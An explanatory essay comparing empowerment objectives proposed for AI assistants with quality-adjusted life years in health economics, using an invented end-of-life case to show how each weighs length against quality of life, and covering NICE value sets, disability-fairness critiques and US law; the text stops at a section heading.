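# Length of life versus quality of life in empowerment objectives and in health-economic valuation

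## What do empowerment and the quality-adjusted life year measure?

In artificial-intelligence research, empowerment measures how much an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a person, can influence what happens next. Computer scientists devised it to guide the behaviour of machines. In health economics, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measures how much life a treatment gives, with a lower weight for years in poor health. Health services use it to decide which treatments to pay for.

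Some researchers now propose that AI assistants should aim to raise or preserve their users' empowerment. A user of such an "empowerment assistant" will eventually be seriously ill and have to choose between living longer and living more comfortably. Health economics has a well-developed, though flawed, method for quantifying that choice. Researchers have tested empowerment objectives mostly in grid worlds, video games and computer programming, where the choice does not come up.

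### Empowerment, counted in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a general substitute for the goals that engineers otherwise write by hand for each machine. They started from seemingly unrelated examples of gaining options. More sugar around a bacterium lets it survive longer and gives it more places to move to, higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money in the bank gives a person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to prefer positions that left them more legal moves.

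Counting the available actions does not capture this, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines. They treated the world as such a line. The agent's actions go in at one end, and what the agent can sense some steps later comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, that is, the maximum information, in bits, that the agent's possible actions can carry into the later states of its world. In symbols:

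empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the state that follows it, and I(A; S), the mutual information, is the average number of bits of information that S gives about which actions the agent took. The maximum is taken over all possible ways of choosing the actions. Klyubin and his colleagues used the state of the agent's sensors as S, but many later researchers use the state of the world itself.

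A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a person's actions can lead to eight distinguishable futures, three questions are enough to pick out one, because each question halves the number left. Eight futures therefore make 3 bits. A single future makes 0 bits, since there is nothing to choose. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment — An Introduction* that in a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Each doubling adds one bit, so going from 8 futures to 16 adds no more than going from 1 to 2.

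Whether outcomes are distinguishable depends on which differences matter. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have one result if only the visible page matters, but two if the feeling in the hands matters too. Chance also lowers the count. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, informally describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states. It is zero if the agent's choice of action makes no difference to the outcome. For example, if two buttons each set off the same coin toss, the result can be heads or tails, but the person pressing them has 0 bits of empowerment.

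Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Salge and colleagues begin with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a goalkeeper waits for a penalty in the middle of the goal to keep both sides within reach.

A dead agent has zero empowerment by definition, because it can take no actions that affect the future. Salge, Glackin and Polani also treat the loss of all empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, which, they note, gives a machine that maximises empowerment a natural aversion to dying. This equivalence is awkward when the agent is a patient, because a living patient with no perceptible influence on the world would score the same as a dead one, whatever their life felt like to them.

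### Why some researchers want assistants to pursue it

Empowerment appeals to designers of AI assistants because it can be calculated without guessing what the person values. Designers usually have an assistant watch people and infer a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes and so defines what the system tries to achieve. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) lists the difficulties with this approach: people act in ways that serve their stated goals poorly, sometimes do not know their goals, and change their minds, and a system that optimises a slightly wrong reward function can do serious harm.

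*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the alternative with a robot that operates four doors. A person is heading for door C, but a robot that tries to infer the person's goal wrongly concludes that it is B. A robot that tries to increase the person's empowerment would open both B and C, without needing to know where the person wants to go. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

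Du and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid, where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides and an assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that inferred goals did best when it considered only two candidate goals and one was correct. The person then reached the goal in every trial, in 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 50% when every square was a candidate, and to 55% when the assistant considered two candidates and neither was the true goal. The inferring assistant sometimes put a block on the square the person was trying to reach, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded in every trial but was slower, at 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues conclude that inference is the better method when the possible goals are few and correctly listed, and that empowerment is worth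 using when they are many or wrongly listed. In their general method, empowerment is only one term in the assistant's reward, alongside others such as avoiding collisions.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) have since applied the approach to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. The training required no ratings from users. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

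Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go furthest in refusing to guess people's goals. Their system forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals because, they argue, human goals change and observers cannot reliably identify them. They also replace channel capacity with goal-attainment power, which measures how reliably a person could reach each of many possible goals, regardless of which one the person holds. The two measures agree when a person simply chooses among guaranteed outcomes, so eight outcomes give 3 bits on either. Outside the academic literature, Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the broadest claim, that safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values because "It simply needs to empower us". Cannell argues that nearly every final goal is easier to reach with more power, so differences between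 people's values stop mattering over a long enough future.

That reasoning is sound for people we know nothing about who have a long future ahead. Myers and colleagues prove a version of it, showing that over a long enough horizon, maximising a form of empowerment guarantees people a certain minimum average reward, provided that their goals are spread evenly over all possible states of the world. A guarantee about the average is of little use to someone whose goal is known and unusual. Salge and colleagues had already noted that if the state a person wants is not a highly empowered one, a machine that maximises empowerment will not seek it out. A patient who wants to spend a last year quietly at home, free of pain, may well want such a state.

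### The quality-adjusted life year

The number of QALYs is the number of years a person lives in a state of health multiplied by a number for how good that state is. If the person's health changes, the results for each state are added together. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, defines one QALY as one year of life in perfect health.

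The number for the state is its health-state value, which is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Two years at 0.5 therefore make one QALY, the same as one year in full health. In practice, states worse than death are possible and have values below 0, according to a UK government analysis, although NICE's glossary gives the scale as 0 to 1. A year in a state with a negative value subtracts from the total.

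NICE recommends measuring the health-state value with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L, on which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problem to an extreme one, which allows 3,125 different patterns of answers. A table called a value set converts each pattern into a health-state value. These values are based on a survey in which thousands of members of the public judge how good or bad different states would be (NICE, 2025, *Changes to NICE's cost-effectiveness thresholds confirmed*).

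*Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) in healthcare decision making*, an August 2026 briefing by Assefa, Feng and Mihaylova for POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of Helen, an invented 55-year-old patient whose long-term illness puts her health-state value at 0.61. Without treatment, she will live three more years, which amounts to 1.83 QALYs. A new treatment would raise her health-state value to 0.97 and let her live for five years, which amounts to 4.85 QALYs. Of the 3.02 QALYs gained, 1.08 come from better health in the three years she would have lived anyway and 1.94 from the two added years. The QALY is meant to make longer life and better life exchangeable in this way, so the total doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

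To judge whether a treatment is good value for money, NICE divides its extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides and compares the result with a threshold. The government raised this threshold in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. At the new threshold, and before any adjustment for the severity of the illness, Helen's treatment could cost up to about £75,500–£105,700 more than her present care and still count as good value.

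Other countries use the measure less strictly. *How Widely Are QALYs Used in OECD Countries?*, a review from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), found that 33 of the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries use QALYs in some form, and 26 use them formally in decisions on prices and reimbursement. Explicit thresholds are rarer. POST cites a review of 19 high-income countries in which only England, Ireland and the Netherlands had one. In the United States, a provision published by the Social Security Administration as *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research* forbids the health secretary to use a QALY threshold to decide what Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, will cover.

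All these are decisions about budgets. NICE decides whether the NHS should offer Helen's treatment, which she can then choose whether to take. The case below requires scoring one patient's choice in QALYs, a more personal use of the measure than NICE's.

### The case for comparison

A patient with a serious illness can follow one of two courses. Course A is five years in and out of hospital with heavy symptoms, and course B is two years at home in fair comfort. The figures are invented for illustration.

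| | Course A | Course B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life | 5 years | 2 years |
| Daily life | in and out of hospital, heavy symptoms | at home, fair comfort |
| Distinguishable futures in each year | 4 | 8 |
| Health-state value | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The eight futures of a year under B could come from three independent choices: whether to visit a daughter abroad, whether to keep teaching an evening class, and whether to move in with a brother. Under A, hospital admissions rule out the visit, which leaves four futures.

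Course A is life-prolonging treatment, which mainly aims to postpone death. Course B is comfort-focused care, which mainly aims to relieve symptoms and preserve daily life, even if life is shorter. Refusal of treatment is a patient's decision not to start or continue a treatment that doctors offer, so a patient who chooses B is refusing A.

Both measures can show that the patient is worse off in hospital, partly for the same reason. Three of the five questions on the EQ-5D-5L, those on mobility, self-care and usual activities, concern what a person can do, and a person who can do less usually has fewer futures to choose from. The measures differ in how they treat pain and distress. If the patient's pain grows worse but still allows the journey, the class and the move, the health-state value falls, perhaps below zero, while the count of futures stays at eight. Empowerment cannot fall below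 zero, so no state can score worse than being dead. Unlike the QALY, empowerment also has no term for how life is lived. Comfort and agony are distinguishable states, but each would add one future to the count, so eight painful futures make 3 bits, the same as eight pleasant ones.

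## How does health economics trade years of life against quality of life?

The health-state values in the running case, 0.2 for course A and 0.7 for course B, stand in for numbers that health economists obtain from surveys. They use one survey method to ask people how much risk they would accept to be well, and another to ask how much time they would give up.

### Risking death and giving up years

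In the standard gamble, an interviewer describes a state of health. The person can either live in that state for certain or take an imaginary treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them at once. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two options equally good. Full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0, so the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and the state has the same value. If the person finds the options equally good at a 70% chance of success, the state's value is 0.7.

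The answer depends on how the person feels about risk as well as about the health state. Someone who would be miserable in that state but dreads dying next week will accept only a small risk of death, so the state gets a high value.

The time trade-off does without the gamble. The interviewer asks how many years of life a person would give up to live the rest in full health. One option is t years in the state, usually ten, and the other is a shorter life of x years in full health. The interviewer varies x until the person finds the two equally good. Multiplying years by value on each side gives x × 1 = t × value, so:

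value = x / t

A person who thinks seven healthy years are as good as ten years in a given health state would give up three of the ten years to be healthy, so the state has a value of 0.7. At a value of 0.2, the person would give up eight of the ten years.

### States worse than death

The formula cannot produce a number below zero. Someone who would rather die today than spend ten years in the state would prefer even a short healthy life to it, so x is 0 and they have no healthy years left to trade. Researchers address this with the composite time trade-off, which gives such people some healthy years to trade.

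The interview begins with the ordinary question. If the person prefers dying at once to living in the state, the interviewer changes the options. The longer life now consists of ten years in full health followed by ten years in the state, and the shorter one is x years in full health. When the person finds them equally good, 10 + 10 × value = x, which gives:

value = (x − 10) / 10

Suppose someone thinks that nine healthy years are as good as ten healthy years followed by ten bad ones. They would give up one healthy year to avoid the ten bad ones, so the value of the bad state is −0.1. If they would give up five healthy years, the value is −0.5, and if they would give up all ten, it is −1, the lowest possible value. *UK valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues, 2023) gives the range as 1 to −1. The lower limit comes from the design of the question, which includes only ten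 healthy years to give up, so someone who would have given up twenty to avoid the state also gets −1.

### From five answers to one number

The EQ-5D-5L can describe 3,125 health states, too many to ask any one person about, so researchers ask about a sample of them and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. Each answer on the questionnaire is numbered from 1 to 5. For pain or discomfort, the options are none, slight, moderate, severe and extreme. A patient's five answers make a five-digit profile, so 11111 is full health, 11141 is severe pain or discomfort with no other problems, and 55555 is the worst state.

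Under the value set, a score starts at 1 and falls with each problem. The sums are easiest to follow in an older UK value set, which Paul Dolan published in 1997 from interviews in 1993. It was made for an earlier version of the questionnaire, the EQ-5D-3L, which has only three answers to each question: no problems, some problems or extreme problems. The table applies this older value set to three invented cases. One patient could be on course B and another on course A, and the last case is the patient on course A after the pain has become extreme.

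| Deduction for | Course B | Course A | Course A with extreme pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any problem at all | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Mobility | some: 0.069 | some: 0.069 | some: 0.069 |
| Self-care | none: 0 | some: 0.104 | some: 0.104 |
| Usual activities | some: 0.036 | extreme: 0.094 | extreme: 0.094 |
| Pain or discomfort | some: 0.123 | some: 0.123 | extreme: 0.386 |
| Anxiety or depression | none: 0 | some: 0.071 | some: 0.071 |
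| Any extreme answer | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| **Health-state value** | **0.691** | **0.189** | **−0.074** |

The first two results are close to the 0.7 and 0.2 of the running case. In the last column, the patient can do as much as before, but pain alone lowers the value below zero.

The largest deduction for the patient on course A is the 0.269 for having any extreme answer. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports that this deduction applies to 211 of the 243 states, and that 210 of those have values below 0.5. The old value set therefore rated most kinds of serious illness very low.

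### The 2026 UK value set

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) presents the replacement value set. Between January and September 2023, interviewers spoke to 1,200 adults across the four nations of the UK, nearly all by video call. Each participant valued ten states by composite time trade-off, and together they valued 102. The researchers excluded any answer that a participant wanted to reconsider after reviewing it. The worst state has a value of −0.567, about the same as the −0.594 in the old set. In the interview, a value of −0.567 corresponds to giving up about 5.7 healthy years to avoid ten years in that state.

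OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that, of the five questions, those on anxiety or depression and usual activities now carry relatively more weight, and those on mobility and self-care carry less. The question on pain or discomfort still carries the most.

*Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah, Feng and colleagues, 2018) reported an earlier set of values in which ill health was rated much less severely. The 996 participants in England valued health states by time trade-off and also chose between pairs of states. Only 5.1% of the 3,125 states were valued as worse than death, compared with over a third in the old UK set, and the lowest value was −0.285. NICE declined to use these values after independent reviewers raised concerns about the quality of the interview data and the statistical modelling.

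Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, used both the UK and English value sets to score the same answers from 7,169 adults in a national health survey. The choice of set barely changed the overall average, which was 0.891 with the UK set and 0.885 with the English one, but it mattered more among people who described their own health as very bad, whose averages were 0.243 and 0.313. Most of the difference at the severe end came from pain. The survey covered only private households, so it missed people in care homes, many of whom would be in severe health states. Cheng and colleagues also point out that there is no outside standard for judging which value set is more accurate.

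### The two courses in QALYs

With the values in the running case, the calculation is short:

- Course A: 5 years × 0.2 = 1.0 QALY
- Course B: 2 years × 0.7 = 1.4 QALYs

Course B comes out ahead by 0.4, although it is three years shorter. To draw level, course A would have to last seven years or have a health-state value of 0.28. (The same multiplication makes an added year count for less when the patient has a lasting disability, and critics of the QALY call this discrimination.)

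If the patient's pain becomes extreme and the value of course A falls to −0.1, the result changes in kind:

- Course A: 5 years × −0.1 = −0.5 QALY

Each added year now counts as a loss of 0.1. Extending course A to ten years would double the loss, and by this measure the patient would do better to die today than to begin the course.

### What the new value set did to priorities

Switching value sets can also change which course scores higher, even when nothing about the patient has changed. In the UK, NICE adopted the 2026 value set in an interim methods statement on 27 August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI. Cheng and colleagues confirm that the new set applies from that date to all of NICE's standard analyses for adults.

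Biz and her co-authors had worked out in advance what the switch would do. They obtained the economic models behind 39 NICE decisions from 2016 to 2024, replaced the old health-state values with new ones and left everything else alone. To convert the values, they used a survey of 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire. NICE summarised the results when it consulted on the change:

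| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

In the middle group the results were mixed, and the cost per QALY fell in seven cases out of eleven.

The shape of the new scale explains this. Its two ends have barely moved, but most states in between now score higher, and Biz and colleagues found that the worse states rose most. The average over all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. As an invented example, suppose the score for an untreated illness rises from 0.4 to 0.55 and the score for the treated illness from 0.7 to 0.75. A medicine that relieves the illness without extending life used to gain 0.3 QALY a year and now gains 0.2. A medicine that adds a year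 of life in the untreated state used to gain 0.4 and now gains 0.55. Extending life is worth more because the added years score higher, while relieving illness is worth less because there is less room for improvement. The percentage rise in cost per QALY is larger than the percentage fall in QALYs because the same cost is divided by a smaller number. If a gain shrinks to 63% of its former size, each QALY costs 59% more.

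A change of value set could reverse the ranking in the running case. If a new value set raised course A from 0.2 to 0.35 and course B from 0.7 to 0.75, A would score 1.75 QALYs and B 1.5. The longer course would then rank first, even though the patient's symptoms and wishes had not changed.

The change could decide whether NICE recommends a medicine near its threshold, which is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in technology appraisals. With the median changes, a migraine drug at £25,000 per QALY would rise to about £39,700, above the range, while a cancer drug at £38,000 would fall to about £33,400, within it.

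The 59% figure warrants caution because it rests on only eleven results from ten appraisals, for conditions such as migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnoea. NICE warns against applying it to every treatment that improves quality of life. Most of these medicines added very few QALYs, so a small price cut would lower the ratio a great deal. NICE expects no significant harm to patients' access, but it bases this on confidential price data that outsiders cannot check. Lamb reports that the ABPI's own review of 71 appraisals found a similar pattern and that patients could lose access to some medicines, though the ABPI, as an industry body, has an interest in saying so.

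None of the eleven results concerned comfort-focused care for dying patients. Still, the direction of the effect follows from the scale itself, as Biz and colleagues argue, and the effect can apply to any treatment that relieves symptoms without extending life.

The old and new value sets differ in the questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model as well as in the date, and no one can separate the effects of these differences. The new values therefore don't show that the British public has come to care more about living longer. OHE adds that the interviews ask people about their own health. When researchers instead ask how a health service should spend its money at the end of life, many people prefer improving quality of life to extending it. The switch to the new value set has moved NICE's calculations towards extending life.

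### When another year stops being welcome

All of these calculations assume that value is proportional to duration. Interviewers ask about ten years in a health state, and economists apply the answer to five years or two weeks. This works only if people would give up the same share of their remaining life for better health however long they have left, for example three years out of ten or six out of twenty. Health economists call this constant proportional trade-off.

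The assumption is less plausible for very bad states, because people may be willing to bear them for a while but not for long. The longest time a person would want to live in a given state is called its maximal endurable time. In *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026) looked for it in interviews with 21 Australian adults. For instance, they asked participants to choose between a year and six months in very poor health, and then between six months in that state and immediate death.

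Almost half the participants gave answers that no single health-state value can represent. They preferred the shorter period to the longer one, which implies a value below zero, but also to immediate death, which implies a value above zero. They said they could "soldier on" for a time, with limits ranging from three months to two years.

A patient might be able to bear course A for two years but not for five. If asked about ten years of it, this patient may well say they would rather be dead, which gives the state a negative value. The QALY calculation then counts even the first month as a loss, although the patient wants that month. If the interviewer asked about one year instead, the value would be positive, and the calculation would count all five years as a gain, although the patient does not want the last three. The plan that suits this patient is to start life-prolonging treatment and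 stop it later.

Peasgood and colleagues read some of these answers differently. A person who chooses a few weeks in a terrible state over immediate death may simply not want to die without warning. Most participants thought the last weeks mattered for saying goodbye and putting their affairs in order, including handing over computer passwords. The value of that time depends little on how the patient feels, so multiplying weeks by health leaves it out.

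The interviews also cast doubt on multiplying years by quality. When two options had the same level of pain but different lengths of life, some participants ignored the pain. One described putting "a line through it". But the same pain is worse if it lasts longer, and someone who ignores it will see the extra years as pure gain. Some participants also treated the difference between 15 and 18 years as negligible because it was far away, while others thought three years counted the same whenever they came.

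Twenty-one people from a commercial survey panel cannot show how common any of this is, and they chose between pairs of described lives, whereas the UK value set is based on the time trade-off. But Peasgood and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found maximal endurable time with both the time trade-off and the standard gamble. One participant, whom the interviewer considered thoughtful and engaged, preferred three years in the worst possible state to immediate death when thinking of family. The same participant later preferred immediate death to six months in a milder state when thinking of how clean a heart attack would be.

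### People who trade few years

All 21 participants gave up some life for better health in at least some choices, but they differed widely in how much. Those reluctant to give up years cited time with loved ones, the chance of a medical breakthrough and a belief that life has value in itself. Others put quality before length or feared becoming a burden.

These motives affect the health-state value directly. In the time trade-off, if a person would give up only one year in ten to escape a state, x is 9 and t is 10, so the value is 0.9. If a neighbour would give up eight of the ten years, the value is 0.2. The state may be just as painful for both people, and both could tick the same five boxes on the EQ-5D-5L, but they differ in how much they value time alive. The health-state value combines that preference with the burden of the illness in a single figure.

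For the person who answers 0.9, course A is worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 QALYs. Course B could not exceed 2 QALYs even if it restored full health, so life-prolonging treatment is clearly the better choice. For the neighbour, course A is worth 1.0 and course B may well be better. A value set assigns both of them the same figure, estimated from the answers of a cross-section of the public. That is defensible when NICE decides whether the NHS should offer a treatment to thousands of people. For one patient's decision the figure can be wrong, and the remedy is to ask that patient. Even the patient's own answer may change, since some of the Australians said they might choose differently if the illness were real.

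## Does the QALY treat disabled and dying people fairly?

When a health service uses health-state values to decide what to fund, people with low values stand to lose. Suppose a treatment would add ten years to the life of a disabled person whose health-state value is 0.6, without changing the disability. The treatment gains 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs, whereas ten added years for someone in full health gain 10 QALYs. If the treatment costs £300,000 either way, it costs £50,000 per QALY for the disabled person and £30,000 per QALY for the person in full health. Only the second figure is within NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000. NICE appraises treatments for groups, not individuals, so the disadvantage applies to treatments that extend the lives of people with a lasting disability.

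### Double jeopardy

In *QALYfying the value of life*, the philosopher John Harris (1987) argued that QALYs put disabled people in a sort of "double jeopardy". In one example, an accident victim would survive with paraplegia if treated, while another patient would have about five years of perfect health and then die. Both want to live equally strongly. Treating the accident victim might still produce fewer QALYs, and the other patient would then get priority. The accident has already damaged the victim's health, and the QALY calculation then lowers their priority for life-saving treatment because of that damage.

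Harris did not object to using QALYs to choose between treatments for a single patient, as the running case does. But someone who would rather have one healthy year than three uncomfortable ones need not agree that a stranger's healthy year should come before their own three. Harris thought a health service should save as many lives as it can, not as many life-years, because the person who dies is the one who suffers the loss. In another example, six patients would each gain one year from an operation, and a seventh, George, would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as each of theirs. George's operation is cheaper per year gained, so ranking by QALYs puts him first. Harris objected that this gives no value to the other six lives.

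The best-known reply came from Singer, McKie and colleagues, in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*. They asked which rule a self-interested person would choose without knowing which patient they would turn out to be. Suppose there is enough treatment for only one of the two patients in the opening example. If the healthier one always gets it, a person with an equal chance of being either can expect 5 QALYs, half of 10. If a coin toss decides, they can expect 4, half of the average of 6 and 10, so the QALY rule looks better. Harris (1995) disagreed in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*. The chance of getting the treatment is one in two under either rule, and Harris held that a self-interested person would then allocate it at random. Someone who wants the most QALYs should accept the QALY rule, but someone who wants above all to stay alive has no reason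 to prefer it to the coin toss.

Chappell, in *Against "Saving Lives"*, argues that the objection is confused. Everyone eventually dies, so a treatment can only extend a life, and some extensions benefit people more than others. On this view, the accident was unfair, but prioritizing the larger benefit is not a second injustice.

This reply works only if ten more years are a smaller benefit to the disabled person. The 0.6 usually comes from a survey of the general public, and the disability-rights group DREDF argues in *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that the public undervalues life with a disability. Disabled people's own ratings are often higher. Using those ratings would reduce the penalty but not remove it, since ten years at 0.8 still count as only 8 QALYs. *Bursting Bubbles*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, cites a version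 of the complaint that doesn't depend on the ratings: even if a year with a disability is worse, someone who has adapted to it might reasonably want another year as much as anyone else does.

### Crediting every added year equally

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses the prices of new drugs in the United States, uses a measure called the equal value of life years gained. It avoids the penalty by giving every added year the same value, whatever the person's health. In the table, each added year counts as 1.

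| Ten added years for | Health-state value | QALYs gained | Equal value of life years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone in full health | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| a disabled person | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| a patient in severe suffering | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| a patient in a state worse than death | −0.1 | −1 | 10 |

The £300,000 treatment now costs £30,000 per year gained for the disabled person too. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* gives an example in which a treatment raises the chance of surviving a period from 10% to 100%. Quality of life in that period is 0.8 for patients without a prior disability and 0.4 for those with one, so the treatment gains 0.72 QALYs for the first group and 0.36 for the second. With equal value, the gain is 0.90 for both groups.

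The last two rows of the table show the drawback. The measure protects the disabled person by ignoring the health-state value, so it also ignores that value when the patient is in agony. In the running case, course A lasts three years longer than course B and gets 3 points for them. Even if the two years that the courses share keep their ordinary values, B's better quality is worth only 2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 1 point. Course A scores 2 points higher, or 1.4 points higher if extreme pain lowers its value to −0.1. For a treatment that only extends life, the measure amounts to counting survival. It would not satisfy Harris either, because George would still come first.

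Giving equal value to saving a disabled patient and saving a non-disabled one also creates an inconsistency, which John, Millum and Wasserman call the "QALY trap" in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*. Suppose saving either patient for ten years is worth 10, and curing the disability for those years is worth another 4. Saving and curing the disabled patient is then worth 14, while saving the other patient is worth 10, although both end up with ten years in full health. To avoid this, one must either give the cure no value or stop valuing the two rescues equally.

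### What US law forbids

American law mainly targets the penalty on life extension. The ban on QALY thresholds in Medicare comes from the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The same provision, *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*, also applies to the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which the act set up to support such research. When Medicare uses this research, it may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less than extending anyone else's. It also may not use the research to discourage patients from choosing a treatment based on how they weigh a longer life against the risk of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, under which Medicare negotiates some drug prices, repeats the rule about the value of extending life.

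A 2024 regulation from the federal health department, HHS, applies more widely, covering all recipients of the department's funding, including the state agencies that run Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Value assessment methods* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) bars them from denying or limiting a service by using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". HHS declined to extend the ban to measures of quality of life, reasoning that disabled people often benefit when a treatment gets credit for improving their quality of life. Academic researchers may still use QALYs, but a Medicaid agency that uses their results to set a price could break the rule.

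HHS also considered patients who refuse treatment. In one example, a person with advanced dementia develops cancer, and chemotherapy would extend life only briefly, with unpleasant side effects. The doctor may explain this, and the patient may decline because a longer life would not benefit them. But a doctor who presses the patient to decline because of the disability is probably breaking the regulation.

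The value-assessment rule was still in place in autumn 2026, although other parts of the regulation were not. Texas and four other states had sued to overturn the whole regulation, but their settlement with the government removes only provisions on serving disabled people in the community instead of in institutions (*Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment*, 2026). A judge approved the settlement on 23 September, according to the American Association of People with Disabilities, or AAPD (2026). It dismisses the states' remaining claims without prejudice, so they could sue again. HHS has proposed a separate change concerning gender dysphoria, according to Disability Scoop's *States Decline To Drop Lawsuit Threatening Disability Rights Protections* (2026).

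Some members of Congress want a broader ban. In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 to stop federal health programmes from using prices based on QALYs (Ripon Advance, *House advances GOP-led Protecting Care for All Patients Act*), but the bill did not become law. Its successor, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, went to committee in June 2025 and had gone no further a year later.

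### When added life counts as a loss

The penalty is harshest for people whose health-state value is below zero. In *The QALY is ableist*, Schneider (2021) imagines a patient, Alice, whose health state is valued at −0.1. A new treatment would let her live twenty years instead of ten, at no extra cost. The ten extra years count as −1 QALY, which weighs against offering the treatment even if Alice enjoys her life and badly wants to be treated.

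Averages can hide the same effect. Two other patients with Alice's disease, Bob and Claire, have values of 0.2 and 0.4. Their average is 0.3, so a treatment that adds ten years of life gains 3 QALYs per patient. Including Alice lowers the average to 0.167 and the gain to 1.67 QALYs, which makes the treatment 80% more expensive per QALY for all three. Schneider found a real case in NICE's 2019 appraisal of nusinersen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy. For one group of patients, four of the seven health states in the model had negative values, so longer survival in those states reduced the drug's QALYs.

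Schneider accepts that patients can judge their own state to be worse than death and refuse treatment, but objects to letting the public's judgement replace theirs when a health service decides what to offer. Schneider therefore thinks added life should never count as less than zero.

Applying such a floor to every calculation would harm other patients. If palliative care raises a patient's health-state value from −0.4 to 0.3, the care produces 0.7 QALYs over a year. With a floor at zero, it would produce only 0.3, so the calculation would undervalue relief for the patients who suffer most. Schneider recognises that negative values can favour people in very poor health and that the argument may not apply to treatments that mainly improve quality of life.

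### Does being dead have to be zero?

In a doctoral thesis, Schneider (2023), in *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, questions the zero itself and rejects four arguments for it:

- **Dead is a natural zero.** Schneider answers that a natural zero, such as absolute zero in temperature, has nothing below it, whereas many people rate some states below being dead. Zero on the health scale is more like 0°C, a convenient reference point.
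- **Zero time in any state is worth the same as being dead.** Schneider replies that being dead already involves spending no time in that state, so there is no choice between the two and no preference to measure.
- **Any other value would add up for ever, since the dead stay dead.** Economists compare treatments, however, and the endless stretch after both patients have died cancels out.
- **The dead experience nothing.** The other values on the scale come from choices, not from measurements of experience, and people have different ideas of death. One survey participant wanted to give being dead two scores out of 100: 100 in heaven and 0 in hell.

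Moving the zero would not change the comparison between courses A and B, provided that every other value moved with it. Only the gap between living in a state and being dead matters. The choice of anchor matters when researchers average the answers of different people, because they assume that the distance from dead to full health is the same for everyone. In this invented example, two people disagree about which problem is worse:

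| State | First person | Second person | Ordinary average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pain | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Loss of mobility | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.5 |
| Both (the worst state) | −1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |

The ordinary average makes pain look much worse than loss of mobility, although the two people rank them in opposite order. The first person's answers span 2 points and the second's only 0.2, so the first has ten times the influence. But the second person may suffer just as much and be unwilling to give up years of life. Schneider's alternative rescales each person's answers so that their worst state is 0 and full health is 1, which makes the two opinions balance. It then converts the averages back to the QALY scale, where being dead is 0.

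In practice the change may be small. When Schneider applied the method to the old UK data, no value moved by more than about 0.04, and the value of the worst state rose from −0.595 to −0.578. The thesis concludes only that researchers are free to choose another anchor.

### A few good weeks

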